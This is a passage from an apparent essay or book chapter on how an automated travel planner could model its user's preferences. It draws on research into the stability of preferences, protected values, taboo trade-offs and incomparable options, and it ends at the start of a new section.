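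Knowing how stable a person's answers are doesn't help much in predicting them. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added this information to a model of all participants in the same kidney project. The model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and sometimes it fell.

### Stable groups, unstable people

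Moral judgements outside medicine change at similar rates. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas on a seven-point scale, twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, one person would have to die to save five. Nearly half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. This share ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

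Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as stable as answers to such dilemmas. This suggests that answers to the dilemmas are not unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas set one moral concern against another.

Discrete choice experiments look steadier. Luyten and Kessels (2023), in *Stability of Stated Preferences*, report that earlier studies that repeated such experiments, mostly on environmental policy and after gaps of minutes to years, found mostly similar results. Their own study asked people in Flanders to choose between vaccination programmes in December 2019 and again in April 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Among the 612 people who took part both times, only the number of preventable deaths changed significantly in relative importance, becoming less important.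 Luyten and Kessels call the changes relatively small for such an extreme event. But their coefficients imply that a preventable death lost over a third of its weight relative to a case of lifelong illness, which would change how a planner using those weights traded one against the other.

These comparisons also concern groups, whose averages can stay the same while individuals change their answers. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, one set of options appeared twice in the same survey. The share choosing each option did not differ significantly, but only 57.9% of respondents gave the same answer both times. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* reports the same pattern over three to four weeks in interviews about health states in Lebanon. Average utilities from questions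 about gambles moved by less than 0.01, yet 6 of the 21 people interviewed twice changed their minds about which health state was worst.

### What choosing and practice do to the weights

Making a decision can temporarily shift a person's preferences. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as a private office or a long commute, and the importance of salary, holidays, office and commute. The students then chose between a job with higher pay and more holiday and one with a shorter commute and a private office. Their feature ratings favoured the chosen job more strongly right after the choice than before it, but were back near their starting level a week later.

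A second experiment with 82 students included another pair of jobs and a shorter delay. The shift disappeared within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. It lasted longer among students who had taken the better-paid job with the long commute, and Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for this.

The importance ratings, which are closer to a planner's weights, returned less clearly to their earlier levels. In the first experiment, students rated the importance of their chosen job's weak points at 5.7 out of 8 beforehand, 4.6 right after the choice and 4.8 a week later. The group was small and the jobs were imaginary, but the result is a reason to be careful about when the ratings are collected. If a planner interviews the traveller just after she has picked the train, she may play down its price and its thirteen hours.

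Practice may make preferences steadier. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had 39 students make twelve choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rate all the ovens. Of the first six choices, 60% conflicted with the later ratings, compared with 49% of the last six. Random choices would have conflicted about two-thirds of the time, so the students were still far from consistent after practice. Some of the improvement may have come from the later choices being closer in time to the ratings.

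In another experiment, 84 students learned about unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Some practised choosing between pairs with a real trade-off, and others between pairs where one noise was clearly better. The students who practised on the easy pairs felt surer of their preferences afterwards. Hoeffler and Ariely concluded that practising on the harder pairs had made preferences more stable, though the total number of inconsistent choices did not differ significantly between these two groups. The students' greater confidence was therefore not a sign of more stable preferences. A planner that starts with easy questions could leave its user feeling certain about weights she has never had to think about.

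### Error, learning and changed values

Suppose the traveller gave the swing in emissions 60 points in January and gives it 120 in October. Her values may be the same, and one or both answers may have been imprecise. This is random error, which is part of what the random term in a choice model covers. Or she may have learned from nine months of comparing tickets what such a trade-off involves, and now report more accurately what she cares about. Or she may have come to care more about the climate. Hoeffler and Ariely similarly distinguish preferences that settle with experience from acquired tastes, as when people who began with light, sweet beers come to prefer bitter ones.

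Two answers cannot separate these causes, but a longer series can.

| Cause | Pattern in the answers | What the planner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | They go back and forth, about as much after ten minutes as after six months | Average them |
| Learning | They vary at first and settle as she answers more questions | Rely on the later ones |
| Changed values | They agree within a session but drift apart over months, and the new answer lasts | Replace the older ones |

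To tell whether answers change because of practice or because people's values change, an experiment would have to vary practice and elapsed time separately. One group could answer each question twice per session, with sessions on the first day, the next day, a month later and six months later. A similar group would start only at six months. If practice changes the answers, the second group will answer as the first group did on its first day. If events over the six months have changed people's values in a common direction, the second group will answer as the first group does at six months. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in a group average, so the researchers would also check whether each person's answers differ more between sessions than within one.

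Asking a third time helps show whether a changed answer reflects random error or new values. Suppose half of a group favours the train and half the flight, and each person chooses their favoured option 90% of the time and otherwise errs at random. Someone who favours the train will answer "train, then flight" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and someone who favours the flight will do so with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. These two answers therefore don't show which option the person favours, and the third answer will differ from the second half of the time. Among people who gave the same answer twice, only 11% will change on the third. If the first change had reflected new values, the third answer would mostly match the second.

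Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a test of this kind by bringing 241 of their participants back for a third week. The odds of revising a judgement were about five times higher for people who had already revised it the week before, as we would expect from random error. About 16% said they had changed their minds about a dilemma after thinking or talking about it, and these people accounted for only about a fifth of the revisions. Most changes in answers over a week or two are therefore probably due to error. This is weak evidence about changes over nine months, when people have far more time to change their values.

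The planner can also show the traveller both answers and ask which one she stands by, much as Keswani and colleagues later interviewed people about their kidney decisions. She may defend whichever answer she gave last, but her reasons can still help, because "I misread the question" and "I've been thinking about flying since the summer" call for different responses.

### How a stored profile ages

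The reason her answers differ can affect which ticket the planner buys. With the traveller's other weights unchanged, the fast flight and the train tie when emissions have a weight of 100 points. The average of her two answers is 90, which puts the flight ahead by €32. Her October answer alone puts the train ahead by €64. If both answers were noisy reports of a constant weight, the average is the better estimate. If her values have changed, a planner that uses the average buys her the flight, which is €64 worse than the train by the values she holds now.

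Averaging works well against random error. If someone favours one option 86% of the time and her errors are independent, a single answer differs from her usual choice 14% of the time, the majority of three answers 5%, and the majority of five 2%. Her mood on a given evening affects all the answers she gives then, so the planner should spread its questions over several days. It should also vary their form, because averaging does not remove a bias that shifts every answer in the same direction, such as failing to adjust an attribute's weight to the range of its values.

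For slow changes in values, the planner can give older answers less weight without dropping them. Let *s* be the typical random error in an answer, and *d* the typical distance that the true weight drifts in a month, in no particular direction. The uncertainty about an answer that is *t* months old, measured as a variance, is then:

s² + d²·t

The planner weights each answer by one divided by this number. If *s* is 30 points and *d* is 10, the October answer has a variance of 900 and the January answer has a variance of 900 + 100 × 9 = 1,800, so the October answer counts twice as much. The estimate is (60 + 2 × 120)/3 = 100 points, where the train and the flight tie. If the older answer had been from the same week, the estimate would be close to the plain average of 90. If it had been several years older, the estimate would be close to 120.

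The studies above don't give a value for *d*, because the studies of individuals cover only a few weeks and the longer ones mostly compare groups. A planner could estimate *d* for its own user by checking whether answers months apart differ more than answers a few days apart. To do this, it would need the original answers with their dates, wording and ranges, not just the final weights.

The formula also assumes gradual change. If the traveller has a child or loses her job, her old price for an hour may suddenly be wrong, and the planner should ask again straight away. Otherwise, asking again is most useful when the options are close enough that a new answer could change the booking. If one option is far better than the rest, even a large drift would not change the booking, and people hardly ever changed their answers to the obvious kidney cases.

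Boerstler and colleagues note that someone may be indifferent between two patients who need a kidney, but the choice still matters a great deal to the patients. They consider 80% to 90% stability good enough for choosing between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, but too low for allocating organs. For choices with serious consequences, they want researchers to repeat the difficult questions on different days.

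When the planner repeats a question, it should get the new answer before showing the stored one, which could act as an anchor. It should discard the old answer if the traveller sees both and rejects the old one, if her circumstances have changed permanently, or if several recent answers from different days agree with each other but not with the old one. One surprising new answer is not enough, particularly if she gave it just after making a choice or during a week of bad news.

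Delegation makes an outdated profile harder to notice. A traveller who books her own tickets provides new evidence of her preferences with every trip. Once the planner books for her, its purchases reflect the weights derived from the answers she gave last January. If it treated each trip she didn't cancel as a new revealed preference, it would become increasingly confident in those old answers.

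## Can ethical criteria be given weights?

In an additive formula, giving an attribute a weight implies that a large enough gain in another attribute can make up for any loss in it. The traveller's 60 points for emissions put a price of €0.48 on a kilogram of CO2, so a trip with higher emissions will always score better if it is cheap or fast enough. Economists call such preferences *compensatory*.

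Suppose the traveller also refuses to cross picket lines. The ground staff of the airline that runs the fast flight are on strike and picketing the terminal. The flight with a stop leaves from another airport, and the train is unaffected. The planner's designer adds a yes-or-no attribute for crossing a picket line and gives it 50 points, worth €200 at her other weights. The fast flight was €93 ahead of the flight with a stop, so the planner now books the flight with a stop, as she would want. But if that flight sells out and the train fare rises to €450, the train is €258 worse than the fast flight on the other attributes. That is more than €200, so the planner books the fast flight, and she would have to cross the picket line. She could fairly object that she never agreed to do that for any sum.

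### Values that people refuse to trade

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied absolute values that people resist trading for others, especially economic ones. If someone has a protected value for old-growth forest, no sum of money makes up for clearing it, so the forest's weight relative to money would have to be infinite.

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, distinguish refusing a comparison because it is unfamiliar or hard, like pricing a kilogram of CO2 for the first time, from refusing it because making it would be wrong. They cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that it is impoverishing to compare the value of a marriage with an increase in salary. Someone who names any price for a friendship shows that she isn't much of a friend. Practice may help people with unfamiliar or hard comparisons, but there is no reason to expect it to help when they refuse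 because the comparison would be wrong.

Fiske and Tetlock trace the taboo to the ways people organise their relationships. People may share things as a community, defer to rank, keep things even, or exchange at a price. Only the last makes ratios between different goods meaningful, and a trade-off is taboo when it puts a price on something that people govern in another way. If the traveller regards the strikers as members of her own community, asking how many euros she would take to go past them is a bit like asking what she would charge to betray a friend. The same question might not bother someone who sees a strike as a commercial dispute.

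A refusal to trade can make a choice easier. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) asked 84 students in Zurich to rate three kinds of decision on scales from 1 to 7. In a taboo trade-off, such as a village's choice between flood protection and renovating its square, one option involved a sacred value (their term for a protected one). In a tragic trade-off, both options involved sacred values. In a routine trade-off, such as a choice between two jobs, neither option was meant to involve one.

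| Trade-off | Difficulty | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Taboo | 2.34 | 3.28 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.75 |

Taboo trade-offs were slightly more unpleasant than routine ones but easier to decide, which fits the idea that people apply a rule instead of weighing the options. The scenarios don't prove this, because even someone who weighs everything would find it easy to choose flood protection for a village that has just been flooded over a nicer square. Tragic trade-offs, where two rules conflict, matter more for delegation. If the traveller also refuses to fly on principle, and the railway staff are the ones on strike, she can keep both rules only by staying at home.

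### Rules about acts

Baron and Spranca theorize that protected values express absolute rules about actions, not their consequences. Their theory predicts several features of these values, and each was associated with resistance to trade-offs in their five studies. Two of these features are a particular problem for a formula that scores outcomes.

*Agent relativity* means that a rule concerns what the person herself does. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of shares in a company that destroys forests. People with a protected value for forests say they should not buy the shares, even if the purchase would not affect the share price or anybody else's behaviour, so that refusing would not protect any forest.

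The same problem arises with the picket line. If the designer adds an attribute for harm to the strikers, the planner will correctly find that one passenger's booking makes almost no difference to it, and will book the fast flight. The attribute has to describe the traveller's own act, as in "I would cross a picket line". Even this is not enough if the planner can arrange trips for several people. Suppose it could spare two colleagues from crossing by having the traveller cross in their place. If it minimised the number of crossings, it would make the swap, but she would refuse, because her rule is about what she takes part in.

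Baron and Leshner found some evidence for this difference between acting and letting things happen. They asked how much harm people would cause to prevent a greater harm of the same kind, for example, how many children a vaccine could kill if it saved 1,000 from an epidemic. People who expressed more protected values accepted less harm from acting (correlation −0.35).

*Quantity insensitivity* means that the size of the violation makes little difference. People with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Likewise, the traveller may not care whether there are five pickets or five hundred. A price per picket, or any weight based on the number of pickets, would then be meaningless.

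### How firmly people hold them

Baron and Leshner tested whether people mean it when they call an act unacceptable whatever the benefits. In their first experiment, they presented 50 students with 13 acts, such as buying clothes made by children or cutting down an old-growth forest. On average, the students called 57% of the acts unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". When asked to think of a benefit that would justify these acts, the students could do so for about half of them, but they withdrew only about one in ten of their absolute answers.

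In another experiment, some groups reconsidered their answers to half the items. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% among those items but stayed about the same among the others (46% and 47%), so reconsidering some rules did not weaken the rest.

People thought of an acceptable trade in 33 of the 51 cases that began with a protected value. They gave up the value in 17 cases and kept it in 16. Of the 33 trades, 20 were like for like, such as killing some animals to save more of the same species. Such trades show that a rule has exceptions, but a planner can't derive a price in euros from them.

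Small or unlikely violations had a larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as a regulator and decide on a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, cause a wild plant to become extinct. When people said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or not even then, they still approved it 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, but only 8% of the time if the chance was one in ten. A further experiment also varied the amount of harm, and people with protected values responded to it about as much as people without them. This conflicts with what people with protected values say about quantity when asked directly.

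Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". The wheat results support this description better than the counterexamples do. People still kept roughly seven in ten of their protected values after being asked to reconsider. The instructions also hinted at the wanted answer by suggesting that people could imagine large enough benefits if they tried. People gave their second answers in the same session, so the change may have been as brief as the shifts Simon and colleagues found after people chose a job. All these experiments were small, and most of the participants were students.

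The form of the question also affects how consistently people apply their protected values. In *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, a small study in an undergraduate journal, Poliquin asked 76 people to consider acts such as dumping factory waste in a river. They contradicted 17% of their protected values when they had to accept or reject specific trades, but only 3% when they had to name the amount that would justify the act. Poliquin suggests that the second question may have reminded people of their rule because it offered "never acceptable" as an answer. A planner that never offers this answer may represent its user as having no such rules.

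### Prices that hardly respond to quantity

People often ignore quantity even when they will name a price. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) collects examples from contingent valuation. In one large survey, people offered only 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. In another, they offered 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented 4.

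If the traveller answers like this, the price she puts on a kilogram of CO2 depends on how many kilograms she is asked about. She might pay €80 to avoid 40 kg and €100 to avoid 400 kg, which works out at €2 a kilogram in the first case and €0.25 in the second. The train saves 400 kg compared with the fast flight, but its extra fare and time come to €320 at her other weights. The planner books the train if it values the saving at €2 a kilogram, or €800 in total, and the flight if it uses €0.25, or €100 in total.

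Economists disagreed about what such results show. Critics including Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman concluded that the surveys do not measure economic value. Defenders such as Michael Hanemann replied that a flat response can be sensible, because people have limited budgets and may care less about a second wilderness area once one is safe. Howard Schuman argued that careful surveys can make people more sensitive to quantity.

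Baron goes through five explanations:

- people treat the question as a request for a donation;
- they pay for the good feeling of giving, which does not depend on how much good it does;
- their budget is limited, or each further unit is worth less to them;
- they forget about similar goods unless the survey mentions them;
- they respond to how important the type of good is, whatever the amount.

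The third explanation, offered by the surveys' defenders, would keep the surveys valid, but it fits the evidence poorly. People who were told that one wilderness area was already safe offered as much for a second as others had offered for the first. A limited budget also cannot explain why people ignored quantity when asked how much they would accept for a loss. The good feeling of giving is an unlikely reason to buy a safety device for one's own car. Telling people that the sum would affect only whether they got the good, not how much of it, did not make their answers more sensitive to quantity, which counts against the donation account. Reminding people of similar goods made their answers slightly more sensitive.

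Baron therefore favours the last explanation. In his work with Joshua Greene, people paid more attention to quantity when the task made it harder to ignore, for instance when they had to specify the size of a budget cut themselves. This is encouraging for multi-attribute methods, in which analysts routinely ask about several levels of an attribute and check the answers against each other. But these studies come from the 1990s, and Baron was assessing a debate in which he had taken a side.

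Because of quantity insensitivity, a planner cannot take one answer about an ethical criterion and scale it up or down for other quantities. This insensitivity is not by itself a sign of a protected value, since it also appears for car safety devices. Some answers aren't about the outcome at all. Baron reports that people would pay more to save seabirds from oil spills than from a new disease, although a dead seabird is the same loss either way. Respondents seem to be judging what people did to the birds.

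### A penalty for making the trade

A choice model can include the dislike of a taboo trade-off as a separate term. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, adapted such a model from transport research and tested it on health policy in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 708 people each made 14 choices between two insurance policies, which differed in the monthly premium and in the number of patients who would die because the insurance did not cover their medicines. The utility of a policy is:

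V = β₁ × deaths + β₂ × premium + τ × T

T is 1 if the policy has more deaths and a lower premium than the other policy, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ applies in only one direction, because paying more to save lives is not taboo. Its size is the same for one extra death as for ten thousand, so the model includes a kind of quantity insensitivity.

Smeele and colleagues estimated one penalty for policies that would lower today's premium and another for policies that would raise it by less than the alternative would. Adding these penalties changed both other coefficients.

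| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more deaths | −0.0399 | −0.0268 |
| €1 more a month | −0.0202 | −0.0467 |
| Implied price of saving 1,000 lives | €1.98 a month | €0.57 a month |
| Penalty if the premium falls | | −0.946 |
| Penalty if the premium rises by less | | −0.431 |

The weight on deaths fell by a third and the weight on the premium more than doubled, so the implied price of saving lives fell by about 70%. The larger penalty is worth about €20 a month (0.946/0.0467).

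In one of their examples, policy A cuts the premium by €5 but causes 5,000 more deaths, while policy B raises it by €15 and prevents 10,000 deaths. Using only the second column's coefficients for deaths and premium, A is ahead by 0.53 and 63% of people would choose it. The penalty then lowers A's score by 0.95, which puts B ahead by 0.41 with a share of 60%. The model without penalties also puts B ahead, with 55%, but only because it overstates the value of each life. The two models may therefore predict the same majority choice in one case but different ones when the numbers of deaths are larger or smaller.

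The same could happen with the traveller. Suppose she would pay €0.20 to avoid each kilogram of CO2, plus €50, regardless of the amount, to avoid choosing a dirtier trip just to save money. Asked about two trips whose emissions differ by 400 kg, she would pay €80 + €50 = €130 for the cleaner one. A planner that left out the fixed €50 would estimate from this answer that she values a kilogram at about €0.33. It would then predict that she would pay €13 to avoid 40 kg, when she would pay €58, and €325 to avoid 1,000 kg, when she would pay €250.

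People's aversion to taboo trade-offs varied a lot, and Smeele and colleagues divided them statistically into three groups. The 31% with the strongest aversion would pay €38 a month to avoid the worse kind of taboo trade-off, while the 17% who cared most about cost would pay about €7. The most averse group agreed more with statements about caring for the vulnerable than the largest group did, and was less religious, so these taboos do not seem to depend on religious belief.

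The second experiment, in which 691 people answered questions about policies for repairing donor organs, gave much weaker results. The policies differed in deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life and the premium. The average penalty was close to zero and not significant. Only one of four groups, with 16% of the respondents, showed a penalty, and it was significant only at the 10% level.

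The first result also has a simpler reading. The experiment had only two attributes and excluded choices where one policy was better on both, so the cheaper policy always had more deaths and carried a penalty. A penalty on the cheaper policy is equivalent to a bonus for the one that saves more lives, and the prominence hypothesis of Tversky and colleagues predicts such a bonus whether or not people feel moral discomfort. In the models with several groups, Smeele and colleagues also set a penalty to zero whenever the estimate showed a significant liking for taboo trade-offs, reasoning that this would contradict the theory. They did not test whether the model predicts new choices better.

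The model is awkward for a planner because whether a trip carries the penalty depends on the other trips on offer, so its score can change when a cleaner but more expensive trip appears. The model also remains compensatory. In the insurance experiment, an extra saving of about €20 a month offsets the average person's larger penalty, so the model describes someone who feels uneasy about a trade better than it describes someone who refuses to make it.

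### How people describe their own rules

A survey of people's choices does not show what they were thinking. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. In each of three cases, participants chose between two patients and explained their choice. Two of the cases came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which people had often changed their answers.

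Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or otherwise treated an attribute non-linearly. Several considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One explained that a child's suffering at losing a parent was enormous whether there was one child or two. Others began to count time on the waiting list only when it approached five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Many said that weighting the attributes was closest to what they had been doing, but when asked for the weights, they could say only which were larger.

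Keswani and colleagues conclude that the linear models common in this field do not fit how people make moral decisions. Some of their findings are less of a problem for multi-attribute utility methods, which have never required linear models. If one dependent counts as much as several, the analyst can set the attribute's value to 0 for none and 1 for one or more. If dependents matter only when they are young, the analyst can assess number and age together, as with travel time and seat comfort.

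Other rules do not fit any value function. One person put years of life gained first, and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years, and three patients need the kidney:

- Ana would gain 20 years and has no dependents;
- Ben would gain 17 years and has one;
- Cem would gain 14 years and has two.

Ana and Ben are close, so Ben gets the kidney because he has a dependent. Ben and Cem are also close, so Cem gets it over Ben. But Ana would gain six years more than Cem, which is not close, so she gets it over him. The rule sounds reasonable for each pair, but it produces a cycle. The interviews covered only pairs, so we can't tell from them whether this person would stick to the rule after seeing the cycle. The choices were also hypothetical, and people's explanations may differ from what led them to choose.

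### Four ways to represent a picket line

A planner can represent the traveller's refusal in at least four ways:

- With a *weight*, crossing a picket line counts against a trip by a fixed amount, such as €200.
- With a *threshold*, she sets a limit, such as a 1% chance of meeting a picket line. The planner excludes any trip above the limit and ignores differences below it.
- With a *veto*, the planner excludes any trip that crosses a picket line or might do so.
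- With *strict priority*, also called a lexicographic rule, the planner first compares trips on the picket line alone, and uses the other attributes only to break ties.

If a picket line is certain to be there, a threshold and a veto have the same effect. The four approaches have different effects when avoiding the line is expensive, when no trip avoids it, or when the line might not be there.

| | Avoiding the line costs €93 | Avoiding it costs €258 | Every trip crosses a line | Risks of 0.1% and 0.2% |
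|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of €200 | Avoids it | Crosses it | Books the best trip on the other attributes | Counts the difference as €0.20 |
| Threshold of 1% | Avoids it | Avoids it | Books nothing | Ignores the difference |
| Veto | Avoids it | Avoids it | Books nothing | Rejects both trips |
| Strict priority | Avoids it | Avoids it | Books the best trip on the other attributes | Takes the 0.1% risk at any price |

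If only the first situation ever came up, the choice among the four would not matter, and a designer who tested the planner only on ordinary trips might never notice a difference.

Strict priority handles risk badly, even though it seems the most faithful way to represent a value that comes before everything else. If the train has a 0.1% chance of meeting a picket line and a flight has a 0.2% chance, the planner will pay any fare and accept any delay to take the train. Since two trips rarely have exactly the same risk, the other attributes will hardly ever matter. When every trip crosses a picket line, the planner still sends her across one, because all the trips tie on that criterion. Strict priority also breaks the continuity condition in Debreu's theorem, as did the preferences of the traveller who ranked journeys by CO2 alone.

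A veto gives the right result in the last case for someone who would rather stay at home. But a strict veto would exclude almost every journey, because any journey might run into a strike. Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment suggests that many people with absolute rules would accept a tiny risk, so a threshold is more realistic.

A 1% threshold makes the planner ignore a 0.9% risk but pay any sum to avoid a 1.1% risk. Small risks also add up. Someone who takes 20 trips a year, each with a 1% chance of a picket line, has an 18% chance of meeting at least one in a year and a 63% chance within five. Baron and Leshner similarly note that a small probability becomes a frequency when a policy decision recurs often enough. To account for this, the traveller could set a limit for the whole year instead of for each trip.

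A very large weight avoids some of these difficulties. If crossing a picket line loses 1,000 points, the other three attributes cannot make up for it, since their ranges total only 240 points. In choices without risk, the planner then acts as though avoiding the picket line had strict priority. But 1,000 points correspond to €4,000, so the planner would pay only €4 to reduce the risk of crossing one from 0.2% to 0.1%. This is probably the best case for using a weight, although the traveller never gave the €4,000 figure. It follows from the designer's choice of a weight large enough to keep her from crossing a picket line, and so does the €200 value the planner now places on avoiding a 5% risk.

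None of the four representations specifies which acts the rule covers. She may think that taking a replacement bus during a rail strike counts as crossing the picket line, or that it doesn't if the union has told passengers to travel. This question comes before the choice of representation, and a wrong answer would affect all four.

### Does refusing a trade-off only hide it?

Decision analysts argue that people trade off their protected values all the time, even if they don't admit it. Baron and Leshner note that someone who says that life must never be traded for money will still cross a busy street to collect a large cheque. Governments do not spend enough to screen everyone for colon cancer, because the money would have to come from something else. Fiske and Tetlock, who are more sympathetic to taboos, say that officials faced with such choices postpone the trade-off, pass it to someone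 else, or obscure it, which leaves nobody able to check it.

Infinite values also cause problems in public policy surveys. If one respondent gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite too, and everyone else's answers have no effect on it. If another respondent gives infinite value to something that conflicts with preserving the forest, no decision is possible.

Critics reply that some values are not quantities, so analysts have no true price to uncover. Baron and Leshner quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who objects that cost-benefit analysis ignores the possibility that people value endangered species as "unique and irreplaceable higher goods", and has no place for norms that forbid trading them for lower ones. On this view, a person who crosses the street accepts a small risk, but she may still be unwilling to sell her life for any sum. An analyst can infer a price for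 her life from that choice only by assuming that she treats risks as expected utility theory requires. Baron and Leshner concede that their own argument about small probabilities depends on this assumption.

The analysts' case is stronger for public budgets, where one person's refusal uses up money that others need, than for the traveller's own trip. She pays the higher fare and loses the hours herself, and her infinite price does not distort a group average. If she wants a rule, even one an economist would find inefficient, there is little reason for the planner to replace it with a price. There is more reason if she books for a department, because her colleagues would then bear some of the consequences of a rule they may not agree with.

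Baron and Leshner's questions are still useful for finding out her rule. The planner can ask whether she would cross a picket line to reach a dying parent, whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strike counts, and what she would do if two of her rules conflicted. The designer could learn from her answers where the exceptions are and whether a threshold or a veto fits better. The planner would not need to ask what she would charge to cross, a question she might find offensive or refuse to answer.

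The planner can also show her the trade-off without asking her for a price, by reporting after a year that her rule added, say, €340 to her fares and 11 hours to her journeys. An analyst would want her to have those figures. Someone who agrees with Raz might prefer not to see them, so the planner could also ask her whether she wants to.

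## Can a person have no preference between two options?

A traveller who refuses to cross a picket line can use that rule to rank her trips easily. A traveller without such a rule may compare the train with the fast flight for an hour and still be unable to say which she would rather take. The standard formulas cannot represent that answer, so an analyst can record it as indifference, or make her choose and record the choice as a preference.

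### The small-improvement test

Suppose the traveller cannot rank the €320 train against the €240 fast flight, and the planner then finds the same flight for €235. She obviously prefers the €235 flight to the €240 one, but she still cannot rank it against the train. This shows that she was not indifferent:

1. Assume that she is indifferent between the train and the €240 flight.
2. She prefers the €235 flight to the €240 flight.
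3. By transitivity, she must then prefer the €235 flight to the train.
4. She doesn't, so the assumption is false.

Since she doesn't prefer either of the original trips and isn't indifferent between them, they are incomparable for her.

One objection is that indifference may not be transitive when differences are small. Luce used the example of a row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. A person may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last. Similarly, the traveller may ignore €5 when the trips differ by nine hours and 400 kg of CO2. The planner can try larger discounts. "Roughly indifferent" describes her well enough if €10 settles the choice, but badly if even €50 doesn't. There is no sharp line between these cases, so the size of the discount she needs is more informative than a yes or no answer about whether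 she is indifferent.

Another objection is that she may have a preference without knowing it. If she slightly prefers the train, €5 off the flight won't change her mind. Discounting the train as well helps reveal such a preference, but the test can't rule out every preference she hasn't noticed.

### Incommensurability, parity and vagueness

Philosophers use the same test to ask whether one option is better than another, not just whether someone prefers it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. A well-known example based on his work is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. A slightly higher salary makes the legal career better than it was, but not necessarily better than the musical one. According to Raz, reasons don't settle such choices, so a person may reasonably choose either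 career. This fits the experience of people who don't think choosing the other career would have been a mistake.

The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that a difference in kind doesn't by itself prevent comparison. A brilliant career in music is clearly better than a hopeless one in law. Raz therefore has to explain why the comparison fails when both careers are good.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang uses this point to argue for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity and imagines Talentlessi, a very bad artist in the same field as Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She then imagines a series of artists, each slightly more creative than the last, leading from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. If a small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable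 one, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. But neither is more creative, and the small-improvement test shows that they aren't equally creative, so Chang says they are *on a par*.

The series is the weak point, because the same kind of argument can "prove" that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Chang replies that borderline cases of vague words are different. We can arbitrarily decide whether to call a man with thinning hair bald, and nothing is left to find out. But if we chose between Mozart and Michelangelo by flipping a coin, we would still want to know how they compare.

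Broome argues in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that vagueness explains these cases after all. His argument can be applied to the price of the fast flight. At €100 the flight is clearly better than the train, and at €500 the train is clearly better. If the trips are definitely incomparable at the fares in between, there should be a fare at which the flight stops being better. An exact cutoff is hard to believe, so near that fare it must be indeterminate whether the flight is better.

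Broome then adds his collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Near the boundary, it is false that the train is better and not false that the flight is better, so by the principle the flight is definitely better. This contradicts the assumption that the boundary is vague. Broome concludes that there is no range of fares where the trips are definitely incomparable, only a range where it is indeterminate which trip is better.

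Critics such as the philosopher Erik Carlson reject the collapsing principle. It turns a claim that is merely not false into a true one, and someone who takes vagueness seriously has reason to resist this.

All three accounts predict that the traveller will still be undecided after a €5 discount. Continued indecision is therefore evidence against indifference, but it doesn't show which of the three accounts is right.

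### Whatever she chooses, she prefers

Many economists avoid the question by defining preference through choice. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, describes this as simple if preferences are complete, because a person then weakly prefers one option to another exactly when she chooses it from the two. The case for this view is that the traveller will take the train, take the flight or stay home, and an economist who wants to predict ticket sales has no use for a state of mind that never affects them.

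But being unable to rank two trips can affect behaviour. Suppose the traveller books the €240 flight instead of the train in March, and the train instead of the €235 flight in April. If each booking reveals a preference, she prefers the €240 flight to the train and the train to the €235 flight. She also prefers the €235 flight to the €240 one because it is cheaper, so her preferences form a cycle. The economist has to conclude that her preferences changed or that they are intransitive. She may think she did nothing wrong, because neither trip seemed better on either occasion.

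The economist Michael Mandler argues that "preference" can mean either what a person chooses or what she judges to be better for her. Preferences in the first sense are complete, but reason doesn't require them to be transitive. It is reasonable to expect her judgements to be transitive, but she may not have one about every pair of options. A planner that acts for her needs her judgements. If it treats a forced choice as a judgement, it assumes she has a judgement about that pair when it should be checking whether she does.

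### A set of utility functions

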